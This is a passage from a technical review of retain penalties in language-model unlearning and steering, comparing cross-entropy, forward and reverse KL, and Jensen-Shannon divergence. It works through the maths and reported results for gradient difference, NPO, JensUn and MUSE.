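In the forward-KL problem, the terms that depend on q are −Σ (p − μu) ln q, which gives a difference:

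q ∝ p − μu

This holds as long as μu is nowhere larger than p.

Khalafi and colleagues propose a third version, which keeps KL(q‖p) as the retain term but limits the average of u under q. Its solution is q ∝ p exp(−μu), an exponential weighting of p with −u as the score.

Suppose a model generates horses, cowboys and boats equally often and must forget horses. The images to forget are mostly horses but include some cowboys, because cowboys are often on horseback. Each version in the table uses a value of μ that reduces the share of horses to about 4%.

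| Distribution | Horses | Cowboys | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, p | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Images to forget, u | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Reverse KL | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Forward KL | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Reverse KL with a likelihood limit | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The reverse-KL version damages cowboys most. Because u gives boats a third of the probability it gives cowboys, dividing by u makes boats three times as likely as cowboys. The three-to-one ratio would be the same if both probabilities in u were a hundred times smaller. Subtracting μu removes little probability from either.

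Most of the damage comes from the forget requirement, KL(q‖u) ≥ b, rather than the retain term. The last row uses the same reverse KL to the original model, yet cowboys keep a share of 0.40. Khalafi and colleagues saw the same contrast in a toy model with three clusters of points. When the model forgot one cluster, the reverse-KL version pushed the other two away from the forgotten cluster, and the version with a likelihood limit did not.

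Their larger experiments tested each version on a different task:

- With forward KL, they removed three particular faces from a model trained on photographs of celebrities.
- With reverse KL, they made Stable Diffusion v1.4 avoid several kinds of dog, such as golden retrievers, while still drawing dogs.
- With the likelihood limit, they removed horses from pictures of cowboys, using a smaller version of Stable Diffusion.

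In the first two tasks, the baseline gave every item to be forgotten the same fixed weight, while the paper's method raised each item's weight until that item met its requirement. In the third, the baseline was an existing concept-erasure method with a fixed weight. In all three tasks, the models trained with the paper's method stayed closer to the original model at the same level of forgetting. Training with the likelihood limit sometimes diverged, and the reported results include only the runs that converged.

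These results favour adjusting the weights during training over fixing them in advance. They don't show whether forward or reverse KL preserves more, because only the three-cluster toy task used both.

Khalafi and colleagues also prove that each constrained problem is equivalent to a penalised one with the right weights, even though the KL constraints aren't convex. Their proof for these constraints relies on images forming a continuous space, so it doesn't automatically apply to a language model's finite vocabulary.

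Reverse KL requires a model of the content to forget, because it uses the probability u assigns to whatever the trained model generates. Forward KL needs only examples, because its loss is the cross-entropy on examples from p minus μ times the cross-entropy on examples from u. This loss has the same form as gradient difference.

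## Cross-entropy on retain data and gradient difference

Many unlearning methods continue ordinary training on the retain text, so their retain penalty is cross-entropy. Training for steering vectors can do something similar by mixing ordinary text into the data. Cross-entropy is closely related to forward KL, but it compares the model's predictions with the text itself rather than with the original model's predictions, and it can reward a side effect that forward KL penalizes.

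### A forward KL to the text

Let d be the distribution of the next token in the retain data after a given context. The average cross-entropy is

−Σ d(v) ln q(v) = −Σ d(v) ln d(v) + Σ d(v) ln [d(v) / q(v)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of d, which training can't change, and the second is KL(d‖q). Minimising cross-entropy therefore minimises a forward KL whose reference is the data instead of the original model.

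Cross-entropy is minimized at q = d, so it and KL(p‖q) are minimized at the same q only if d = p. This holds if the retain text is sampled from the original model. The average cross-entropy is then KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, which is constant.

With other text, a change to the model can lower the cross-entropy while raising the KL divergence. Suppose that after "On Sunday they went for a", the original model gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to "walk", "swim" and "sofa", but the words follow this context in the retain data with frequencies of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Changing the model's probabilities to match these frequencies lowers the average cross-entropy from 0.835 to 0.746 but raises KL(p‖q) from 0 to 0.096.

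Real retain sets are more extreme, because a long context rarely occurs twice and so usually has only one continuation. If that continuation is "walk", the loss depends only on the probability of "walk". An intervention that nearly eliminates "swim", giving q = (0.94, 0.01, 0.05), lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.06, even though forward KL is 1.40 and reverse KL is 0.56.

If the text had continued with "swim", the cross-entropy would have risen from 0.80 to 4.61. In a large, varied retain set, such cases partly offset each other because the same weights must predict different continuations of similar contexts. That protection weakens when a model trains on a small set for many epochs and memorizes each continuation.

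### Why cross-entropy teaches the retain answers

The gradient of the cross-entropy is q(v) − 1 for the logit of the token in the text and q(v) for every other logit. Before the first update, the gradient is −0.50 for "walk", 0.45 for "swim" and 0.05 for "sofa", so training starts to raise "walk" and lower "swim" before the intervention has changed anything. The gradient of forward KL, q(v) − p(v), is zero at this point.

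The two gradients always differ by the same amount:

cross-entropy gradient = forward KL gradient + p(v) − 1[v = y]

where 1[v = y] is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others. The forward KL part pulls the model back towards the original. The rest is a constant push towards the answer in the text, and it doesn't fade as training continues. After "swim" has fallen to 1%, for example, forward KL pulls it back up with a strength of 0.44. Cross-entropy with "walk" as the label pushes it down further, with a strength of 0.01.

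Averaged over the data, the constant push is p(v) − d(v), which is zero if the text is a sample from the original model. Even then, each token adds noise, which forward KL avoids by using the whole distribution. Singh and colleagues use a JSD to the original model as their retain term and write that, unlike other methods, "we do not learn the retain answers".

The push is small if the original model already predicts the text well. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 98% and two others 1% each, and the intervention changes these to 50%, 25% and 25%. Cross-entropy rises by 0.67 and forward KL by 0.60. So the choice between the two penalties matters much less on text that the original model has memorized than it does for "walk" and "swim".

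### Where gradient difference came from

Gradient difference combines this retain term with gradient ascent on the forget set. Later papers, including the one by Singh and colleagues, credit the method to *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022). That paper studies a related problem, in which a network learns a series of tasks and a user later asks it to forget one.

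Liu and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the network for any task that the user may want to remove, and deleting the copy on request instead of using gradient ascent. Two of their baselines are closer to gradient difference, because they train a single network to make uniform predictions on the forgotten task while it rehearses saved examples from the other tasks. The paper lists three possible rehearsal losses: cross-entropy, a KL divergence with the trained model as the first argument, and the squared difference between the logits.

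Liu and colleagues also warn that making a model perform badly on the forgotten data can reveal that it once learned them. They tested this on images of digits with shuffled pixels, measuring the Jensen-Shannon distance between networks' predictions on the forgotten task. With one of the two baselines, networks that had never learned the task differed by 0.07 on average from each other and by 0.66 from networks that had learned and then unlearned it. With the deletion method, these distances were 0.10 and 0.09.

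Gradient ascent risks the same problem because it can make an answer far less likely than it would be under a model that was never trained on that answer.

### How the forget term runs away

Each update in gradient difference has four steps:

1. Draw a batch from the forget set and another from the retain set.
2. Compute the cross-entropy on each.
3. Multiply the retain loss by λ and subtract the forget loss.
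4. Change the weights to lower the result.

For a forget token with probability q, the ascent term pushes the logit down with a strength of 1 − q. This strength is only 0.01 when the model has memorized the token and gives it a probability of 99%, but it keeps growing as forgetting proceeds and reaches 0.99 when the probability is 1%. The retain term pushes the logit of each correct retain token up with a strength of λ(1 − q), where q is now the probability of that token, so it weakens as the model learns the token. The balance therefore shifts towards forgetting during the run, until the damage to the retain text is large enough to strengthen the retain term again.

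The loss values show the same imbalance. Lowering a forget token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion makes no practical difference, but it improves the ascent term by 6.9. With equal weights, that would offset a fall in a retain token's probability from 90% to 0.09%. A larger λ makes the retain token's fall count for more, but the objective still has no minimum, because cross-entropy on the retain set can't fall below zero and the ascent term can fall without limit.

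Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the problem to a factor of 1/q. The gradient of ln q with respect to the weights is 1/q times the gradient of q, so the tokens the model has already forgotten get the largest multiplier. Softmax cancels this factor at the logits, because the gradient of q there is proportional to q. The remaining push, 1 − q, is still strong enough to cause damage because it never stops.

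Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's forget loss by a power of its current probability, so the token has less effect on the update as it becomes less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO), an earlier method, similarly reduces the weight of a whole answer as that answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model.

Wang and colleagues tested these forget losses with the same type of retain penalty, a KL divergence to the original model. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 10% of the invented authors in TOFU. Extraction strength measures how much of the answers the model can still reproduce.

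| Forget loss | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.029 | 0.664 |

Changing the forget loss raised the retain score from zero to 0.664, so a KL retain penalty was evidently not enough to protect retain performance from gradient ascent in this test.

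Doshi and Stickland saw similar damage when they combined gradient ascent with a KL retain term to remove biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. On ordinary web text, the average cross-entropy per token rose from 2.1 to 21.5, so perplexity, its exponential, rose from 7.9 to 2.13 billion. They had selected training checkpoints that still scored above 50% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so a model can pass such a test while its predictions on running text are almost useless.

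With cross-entropy as the retain term, the damage can be just as severe. Singh and colleagues found that models trained with gradient difference often repeated a single token. The forgetting was also shallow. In one run, the share of forget facts the model could still state fell from 76% to 2%, but further training on unrelated facts brought it back to 51%. *GROM* (2026), which proposes a one-step weight edit, reports that gradient difference reduced the knowledge score on retain material about the Harry Potter novels to 0.13, compared with 0.00 for gradient ascent alone.

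### Better retain scores, worse responses

Singh and colleagues varied the weight of the retain term in gradient difference and kept the forget weight at 0.5. Their forget set has 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The retain set has 400 training questions about related events. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 60 epochs at each retain weight, and a language model judged the answers.

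Forget accuracy in the table counts a fact as remembered if the model gives it in response to any of several versions of the question. The win rate compares the model's responses to 100 general instructions with the original model's, so 0.5 means equal quality.

| Retain weight | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 52.6% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
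| 0.5 | 0.0% | 58.9% | 58.4% | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 5.0% | 69.5% | 57.4% | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 59.5% | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 8.0% | 78.0% | 59.6% | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 16.0% | 79.9% | 60.3% | 0.29 |
| 0.98 | 67.0% | 84.4% | 60.1% | 0.18 |

At every weight, the model answered more retain questions correctly than the original did and gave much worse responses to general instructions. A penalty that preserved the original behaviour would have kept both figures close to those in the first row.

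The retain accuracy here is measured on the training questions and reworded versions of them, so the model had already been trained on the answers. The run with a weight of 0.5 gained about 6 points on the questions it had trained on. Singh and colleagues also tested it on 100 held-out questions about other related events, where its accuracy was 48.8%, about 11 points below the original model's 60.1%.

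The ascent term is the obvious cause of the low win rates, but it may not be the only one. At a weight of 0.98 the model had forgotten very little, yet its win rate was the lowest. Halving the learning rate at a weight of 0.5 also led to much less forgetting, with a forget accuracy of 42%, but the win rate was still only 0.26. The retain answers are single words or short phrases, and training on them for 60 epochs may by itself have damaged the model's ability to write longer responses. A run with the retain term alone would test this. Small differences between the win rates mean little, because each is based on only 100 instructions.

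The sweep can't show what a different retain penalty would have done with the same forget loss. Models trained with a JSD retain penalty in the same experiments had win rates of 0.48 to 0.52, but they also used a different forget loss. Changing the forget loss can have a large effect even when the retain term is still cross-entropy. NPO with a cross-entropy retain term scored 16.4% on the retain training questions, far below every gradient-difference run in the table.

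A second experiment supports the idea that the gains came from practice. Singh and colleagues made Phi-3 Mini forget ten famous people from the RWKU benchmark. The retain text described ten other people who didn't appear in the test. Gradient difference lowered retain accuracy from about 60% to between 36% and 40%, depending on the question format. Gradient difference had a win rate of 0.42, much better than in the first experiment, but the learning rate was about 17 times lower.

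### Comparisons with the same forget loss

Isolating the effect of the retain term requires keeping the forget loss fixed and changing only the penalty. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this with two forget losses, gradient ascent and NPO. In the News part of its benchmark, a model must forget some BBC articles and retain others. In the Books part, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain fan-written encyclopedia pages about them.

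The scores measure how closely a model's output matches the reference text or answer. In the table, "Verbatim" covers continuing passages from the forget set, and the two knowledge columns cover answering questions. The retrained model never saw the forget set, so its scores show what ideal unlearning would achieve.

| Task and forget loss | Retain term | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
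|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original model | none | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained model | none | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| News, gradient ascent | Cross-entropy | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| News, gradient ascent | KL | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| News, NPO | Cross-entropy | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| News, NPO | KL | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Books, original model | none | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Books, retrained model | none | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
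| Books, gradient ascent | Cross-entropy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Books, gradient ascent | KL | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| Books, NPO | Cross-entropy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| Books, NPO | KL | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

Without a retain term, both forget losses reduced all three scores to zero on both tasks. In all four combinations of forget loss and task, adding KL preserved 5 to 27 points more knowledge of the retain data than adding cross-entropy, but it also left more verbatim memory of the forget text.

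On Books, the KL versions came close to the retrained model on both forget scores, while the cross-entropy versions fell past it to zero. The News results are more mixed. With gradient ascent, cross-entropy brought forget knowledge close to the retrained model's level, while KL left it well above. With NPO, KL did slightly better than cross-entropy on both knowledge scores but worse on verbatim memory.

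Lee and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could tell that the forget articles had been in the training data. A model that matches the retrained model scores zero. On News, the original model scored −99.8, and gradient ascent with KL barely changed the score, to −96.1. With cross-entropy the score was 108.1 because the loss on the forget articles had become abnormally high, which is the kind of giveaway that Liu and colleagues warned about.

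These results favour KL for limiting forgetting, but they don't establish that it offers a better trade-off. The models in each pair differed in how well they had forgotten, so the KL penalty may simply have been stronger.

The stopping rule may also have left the models little time to learn the retain text through cross-entropy. Lee and colleagues stopped a run after the first epoch in which the model's retain knowledge fell below that of the retrained model. On Books, the original model starts below this threshold, so a run ends after one epoch unless retain knowledge rises by more than 7 points. On News, it starts only 0.2 points above the threshold. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, trained for 60 epochs.

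*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) raises a broader objection to MUSE. The benchmark's questions cover only a small part of the large collection of sentences that models have to forget. The paper argues that MUSE therefore can't support robust conclusions, even though the paper's own method did well on it.

Wang and colleagues compared the retain terms differently, by measuring how each one changes the model at every training step. They computed the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the model's loss on the retain data. A small update should lower the retain loss if the dot product is positive and raise it if the dot product is negative. With NPO as the forget loss on TOFU, both cross-entropy and KL helped retention. KL helped more, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as the default.

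That result is surprising because the dot product measures retention by cross-entropy, which should favour a cross-entropy penalty. However, the stronger effect at a given weight is again partly due to scale. The result is also a prediction about small steps on one model, Llama-2-7B, and the paper's benchmark of final scores uses only KL.

In the *RKLD* results on TOFU, adding a KL penalty preserved more utility than adding cross-entropy but led to worse forgetting. All three comparisons suggest that KL restrains a model more than cross-entropy does at the settings tested.

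TOFU and MUSE may understate the difference between the two penalties. Both benchmarks first train the original model on the retain set, so it already predicts much of that text confidently, and further training with cross-entropy can improve it less. In the sweep by Singh and colleagues, the original model could answer only about half of the retain questions, which left plenty of room for the gains in the table.

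### Names and current practice

It is still common to pair each forget loss with each of the two retain terms. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* does this with four forget losses to form its baselines. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), which studies whether unlearning also works for data that resemble the forget set, does it with three.

Inconsistent labels make results hard to compare across papers. Retain cross-entropy is "GDR" in *MUSE*, "GDN" in *Forgetting Similar Samples* and "GD", short for "Grad Descent", in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*. Wang and colleagues also write "GD", short for "gradient difference", but use it for the retain term alone. The KL retain term isn't always a forward KL either, since *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) puts the trained model first in the divergence.

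Wu and Zhou call forward KL the standard retain penalty, but new methods still use cross-entropy. Garber and Tirer use it in EMDU, though they drop the retain term on benchmarks that have no retain set. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses forward KL to a specially constructed target on the forget set and ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set.

### The case for cross-entropy

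The most practical argument for cross-entropy is that it needs only the retain text, whereas a KL penalty also needs the original model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. A simple implementation of the KL penalty therefore keeps a second copy of the model in memory.

Engineers can avoid the second copy by computing the original model's logits once and saving them, as Singh and colleagues suggest. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and two bytes per logit, the saved logits for the 1.6 million retain tokens in MUSE News would take up about 100 gigabytes. Steering needs neither a second copy nor saved logits, because switching off the vector recovers the original model, so the comparison requires only an extra pass through the network. The same is true of unlearning methods that train a small removable set of weights.

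Either penalty can repair predictions on the retain text after an intervention damages them. KL can at most restore the original model's predictions, while cross-entropy can also correct the original model's mistakes. Cross-entropy also acts from the first step, before there is any damage to repair.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Disentanglement Unlearning*, show how this works for a small update. To first order, the change in the retain loss is the dot product of its gradient and the update. An update perpendicular to all the retain gradients therefore leaves the retain loss unchanged. Their method splits the forget gradient into two parts, discards the part that lies in the space spanned by the retain gradients, and adds a step that lowers the retain loss. If g is the retain gradient, ρ the step size and β the weight of the added step, the first-order change in the retain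 loss is

−ρβ‖g‖²

The repair is therefore zero if the retain gradient is zero. If the retain loss is a KL divergence to the original model, every retain gradient is zero before the first update, so there would be no repair. The derivation avoids this problem by using cross-entropy as the retain loss.

Zhou and colleagues added their method to SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model. On TOFU, adding it lowered extraction strength on the forget set by up to 62% and raised it on the retain set by up to about a third. These gains come from changing the direction of the updates, so they aren't evidence that cross-entropy would outperform KL without that change.

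Whether repair is desirable depends on the goal of unlearning. If the goal is to imitate a model retrained without the forget set, the original model can be the wrong reference. On MUSE Books, the retrained model scored 74.5 on retain knowledge and the original only 66.9, so a KL penalty that worked perfectly would keep the model at the lower score. Cross-entropy on the retain set is the loss that produces the retrained model, but when combined with the forget losses on Books, it ended far from the retrained model's score.

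If the aim is to leave all other behaviour unchanged, new knowledge is a side effect, even when it is useful. It can also hide other damage, as it did when retain accuracy rose while response quality fell. Developers who use cross-entropy therefore need to test on held-out questions. If the retain examples come from evaluation data, as in the public MDU code, a cross-entropy penalty trains the model on the answers to the questions used to evaluate it.

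## Jensen-Shannon divergence as a retain penalty

A penalty that compares the intervened model with the original can use Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) in place of KL. Singh and colleagues do this in an unlearning method called JensUn, which forgot slightly more and preserved more than a KL version of the same method. Unlike KL, JSD is symmetric and has an upper limit. The limit may make training more stable, but it also means that ruining the model's outputs on a few retain prompts adds little to the penalty.

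### Where the limit and the symmetry come from

JSD compares the two models' distributions, p and q, with their average, m. Because m is half p and half q, no token can be more than twice as likely under p or q as it is under m. So neither logarithm in the formula can exceed ln 2, and neither can JSD. It reaches ln 2 only when no token has nonzero probability under both models.

The symmetry also applies to individual words. A word whose probability falls from a to zero adds ½ a ln 2 to JSD, and so does a word whose probability rises from zero to a. Forward KL is infinite in the first case, and reverse KL is infinite in the second. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but the target of a forget loss often contains many zeros, for example when it puts all its probability on one token of a refusal.

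In *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer*, Xiang, An and colleagues (2026) chose JSD for both properties. They train a model on images and text to match the predictions of a frozen copy that is given a hint. They argue that a KL in one direction could bias the match when the frozen copy is very confident. To save memory, they compute JSD on a limited number of tokens and correct for the rest. A retain penalty could use the same shortcut.

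### JSD as a guessing game

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and draws one word from p if it lands heads or from q if it lands tails. JSD is the mutual information between the word and the coin, meaning how much we can learn from the word about which model produced it. It is at most ln 2, the information in one fair coin flip.

In the breakfast example, where the intervention raised "coffee" from 0.70 to 0.90 and lowered "tea" from 0.25 to 0.05, JSD is 0.043. The observer's best strategy is to guess the intervened model after "coffee" and the original after "tea", which is right 60% of the time. A general bound based on the mutual information limits accuracy to at most 64.5%.

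*Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea for forgetting. Its example is a model trained on two newspapers' reports of the same event, only one of which its developers may use. The model should lose the wording unique to the unauthorized report but keep the facts that both contain. The loss averages the model's predictions over a batch of retain text and over that batch combined with forget text, then penalizes the JSD between the two averages. A low value means that adding the forget text hardly changes the average prediction, so a detector given a token drawn from one of the averages can do little better than guess which one it came from.

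Xu and colleagues considered KL for this loss but preferred JSD because it is bounded, has this interpretation and uses a midpoint that moves with the model during training. Their retain penalty is a reverse KL, with the updated model as the first argument. The first two reasons for preferring JSD would also apply to the retain penalty, although the paper doesn't use JSD there.

### A weighted form between the two KL directions

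A weight β between 0 and 1 can shift JSD towards either KL direction:

JSD_β = β KL(p‖m_β) + (1 − β) KL(q‖m_β), with m_β = βp + (1 − β)q

Ordinary JSD is the β = ½ case of a weighted form. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) use the weighted form for distillation in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, where they teach small models to identify which entity a name refers to, such as whether "Mercury" means the planet, the element or the singer. They describe the weighted form as recovering forward KL as β approaches 0 and reverse KL as β approaches 1.

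The β-weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence goes to zero as β approaches 0 or 1. Dividing it by β(1 − β) makes it approach a KL divergence at each end instead, and makes every version penalize small changes equally. At β = ½, this multiplies the divergence by 4. The table gives the rescaled values for two changes to the original probabilities of 0.50 for "walk", 0.45 for "swim" and 0.05 for "sofa".

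| β | "Swim" falls to 0.01, "walk" gains | "Sofa" rises to 0.998 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (forward KL) | 1.40 | 5.71 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 2.34 | 2.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 2.59 | 3.61 |
| Approaching 1 (reverse KL) | 0.56 | 2.98 | none |

A small β therefore keeps part of forward KL's sensitivity to dropped words while limiting the penalty. Haffoudhi and colleagues' main comparison uses only the two ends of the range of β, so it doesn't show whether values in between work better. Sweeping β without rescaling would also change the penalty's strength.

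### The two losses in JensUn

JensUn applies JSD to both parts of the objective:

- The forget loss compares the model's predictions with the refusal "No idea". At each position in the refusal, the target puts all its probability on the correct token. The loss adds up the JSD over these positions and averages over the forget questions.
- The retain loss compares the model's predictions with the original model's at each position in a retain answer. It adds up the JSD over the positions and averages over the retain examples.

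In the main experiment, the forget loss has a weight of 1 and the retain loss a weight of 0.5.

The argument for JSD rests on a lemma about the forget loss. If the model gives a refusal token a probability of r, the absolute gradients over all the logits add up to

2(1 − r) under KL(target‖q)

(1 − r) r ln[(1 + r)/r] under JSD

At the start of unlearning, the model is unlikely to answer "No idea" to a question it knows, so r is small. At r = 0.01, the sum is 1.98 under KL but only 0.046 under JSD. At r = 0.5, it is 1.00 under KL and 0.27 under JSD. The sum under JSD is never more than 35% of the sum under KL.

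Singh and colleagues argue that the large early gradients under KL change the model before the retain loss, whose gradient starts at zero, can take effect. Under JSD, both gradients start small, which they describe as balanced. Their measurements during training fit this account, since utility fell sharply at the start with KL but hardly changed with JSD.

JSD's flatness makes the forget gradient small and also makes JSD slow to correct a confident error. This is a weakness in a retain penalty, but it helps in the forget loss if it keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

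"Balanced" is also an overstatement, since the retain gradient starts at zero and any nonzero forget gradient is larger. Singh and colleagues also train with AdamW, so a small forget gradient doesn't guarantee a small update. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the forget gradient dominates early in training and the retain gradient later. Their improved method, JensUn++, multiplies the forget loss by the size of the retain gradient divided by the size of the forget gradient. It skips this step while either loss is below 0.00001. Without that exception, the multiplier would be zero at the start and training would never begin.

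### Results on historical facts and famous people

Singh and colleagues tested JensUn with the same model and historical questions as in their gradient-difference sweep, but trained for 10 epochs instead of 60 and used five paraphrases of each question. They evaluated each forget question in several versions, some with retain questions added to the prompt. They measured retain accuracy on the 100 held-out questions and win rate on 300 instructions.

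| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0% | 46.8% | 57.5% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 57.6% | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12.0% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 0.37 |
| KL in both losses | 1.0% | 51.3% | 58.1% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 |

RMU, which pushes the model's activations on forget text in a random direction, preserved more retain knowledge than JensUn but removed less of the forget-set knowledge and damaged general knowledge. Compared with the KL version, JensUn kept about 5 points more retain knowledge and gave much better responses, with almost the same MMLU score.

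On the ten famous people from RWKU, JensUn lowered Phi-3 Mini's forget accuracy from 91.0% to 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank questions and from 78.6% to 6.1% on ordinary questions. Gradient difference lowered both to about 22%. JensUn's responses were as good as the original model's, with a win rate of 0.52, but its accuracy on retain questions fell from about 60% to between 41% and 42%. The comparison on this benchmark does not include a KL version.

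Peleg and colleagues found weaker results for JensUn in a harder test. They used it to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget four topics one after another, then tested the model with paraphrased, reversed and indirect questions. The model still revealed 14% of the facts, and 77% of its answers to questions about the forgotten topics were gibberish, often because it began the refusal and then kept writing. Its response quality score was 38.1, compared with 47.4 for gradient difference, on a scale where 50 matches the original model. JensUn retained slightly more knowledge than gradient difference, at 50.0% against 47.4%. Using JSD in both the forget and retain losses therefore doesn't reliably protect response quality.

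The model trained with JensUn++ revealed 3% of the facts, produced no gibberish and scored 48.5 for response quality. JensUn++ keeps JSD in both losses but also changes the refusal, the training examples and the balance between the losses, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

### Relearning tests

A model that seems to have forgotten something may recover it during later training. Singh and colleagues tested this by training the unlearned models for 600 more steps, either on the retain set or on 200 unrelated questions about subjects such as geography and sport. The table shows forget accuracy before and after this training.

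| Method and number of unlearning steps | Before relearning | After unrelated questions | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL in both losses, 200 | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| KL in both losses, 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU, 200 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

In a stronger test, a JensUn model was retrained on the forget questions for two of the five topics. After 1,000 steps, it could answer 9 of the 60 questions on the other three.

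These large differences aren't direct evidence about the retain penalty, which is no longer active during relearning. JSD may have helped mainly by letting unlearning run longer without damaging the model. The length of unlearning matters for other methods too. In an earlier version of the paper, after 2,000 steps, gradient difference went from 0% to only 3% when the model relearned the retain set, while JensUn went from 1% to 18%.

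### Whether the retain term made the difference

JensUn and its KL version differ in both the forget and retain losses, so comparing them can't show how much each loss contributed. The lemma covers only the forget loss, and both retain losses have zero gradient at the start.

The KL version also used a lower learning rate than JensUn (0.000003 compared with 0.00001) and a lower forget weight (0.5 compared with 1). Both used a retain weight of 0.5. Singh and colleagues searched over learning rates, so the lower rate was not simply a handicap for the KL version. In the earlier version of the paper, the model trained with KL failed to forget at lower rates and was severely damaged at 0.000005.

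We can use the lemma to estimate how these settings changed the balance between the two losses. For small changes, JensUn's retain penalty is about a quarter as strong as the KL version's. When a refusal token has a probability of 1%, JensUn's forget loss is only about a twentieth as strong, even with its larger weight, so its retain penalty is about five times as strong relative to the forget loss. When the token's probability reaches 90%, this relative strength is less than half the KL version's. JensUn may therefore have preserved more just because its forget loss was weaker at first.

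Singh and colleagues also leave the direction of the KL version's retain penalty unclear. Their forget loss puts the target first, so it equals the ordinary cross-entropy on "No idea", but for the retain loss they write only that they minimize the KL "between" the two models. Even a clear win for JSD would therefore not show whether it had beaten forward KL or reverse KL. A better test would keep JensUn's forget loss and change only the retain penalty, with λ tuned for each version.

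The results of Peleg and colleagues are better evidence for a broader claim, that matching the original model protects knowledge better than training on the retain answers. They made a model unlearn the Challenger disaster using a narrow retain set. Three methods that trained on the retain answers raised accuracy on the training questions from 27.7% to between 45% and 77%, but lowered it on new questions about closely related topics from 36.0% to between 14% and 24%. JensUn, JensUn++ and RMU, which all train the model to match the original on retain text, stayed within 4 points of the original's accuracy on both sets. However, the methods also used different forget losses, and RMU barely forgot anything under the stricter test. The results don't favour JSD over KL as a way to match the original model.

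### The cost of a bounded penalty

Completely ruining the model's output on one retain prompt adds at most ln 2 per token to the penalty, because JSD is bounded. If an intervention has to cause some damage, ruining a few prompts can therefore add less to the penalty than changing many slightly.

Suppose a retain set has 100 prompts, each with the same original probabilities for "walk", "swim" and "sofa" as before. Two changes satisfy the target loss equally well. One raises the probability of "sofa" to 99.8% on a single prompt, and the other moves 0.15 of probability from "swim" to "walk" on all 100.

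| Penalty, summed over the prompts | One prompt ruined | All prompts changed moderately | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 5.71 | 5.13 | Change all moderately |
| Reverse KL | 2.98 | 4.89 | Ruin one |
| JSD | 0.59 | 1.25 | Ruin one |

Reverse KL is lower here for ruining one prompt than for the moderate changes, but only because "sofa" was fairly likely to begin with. If its initial probability had been one in a million, reverse KL would be 13.8 for the ruined prompt and about 4.6 for the moderate changes. JSD would still be lower for the ruined prompt, because it cannot exceed 0.69 there.

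JSD's upper limit is especially risky when the forget loss is unbounded. Suppose the forget loss is gradient ascent, both losses are averages per token, and λ is 1. Halving the probability of every forget token improves the forget loss by ln 2, which is as large as the JSD penalty can get even if the model is ruined on the entire retain set. With λ = 10, halving those probabilities ten times offsets the maximum penalty. JensUn avoids this problem because its forget loss is also bounded and can't improve further once the model refuses. Using JSD as the retain penalty in gradient difference without also changing the forget loss could therefore make the damage worse.

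JensUn's side effects show some signs of being uneven. Singh and colleagues asked each of the 400 retain training questions in ten different ways. Only 4.2% of the answers were refusals or degenerate repetitions, and 88.2% of the questions never produced a refusal. But the rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes. One would expect this if training concentrated the damage on a few prompts, but it could also happen because some retain questions resemble the forget questions more closely. Measuring the same rates for the KL version would help separate the two explanations.

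The limit also applies to each token, which matters because an error in the first token can ruin a whole answer. If every token has the same weight, getting the first of ten tokens completely wrong adds at most a tenth of the maximum penalty for the answer. JensUn++ raises this share to a half by giving the first token half of the total weight.

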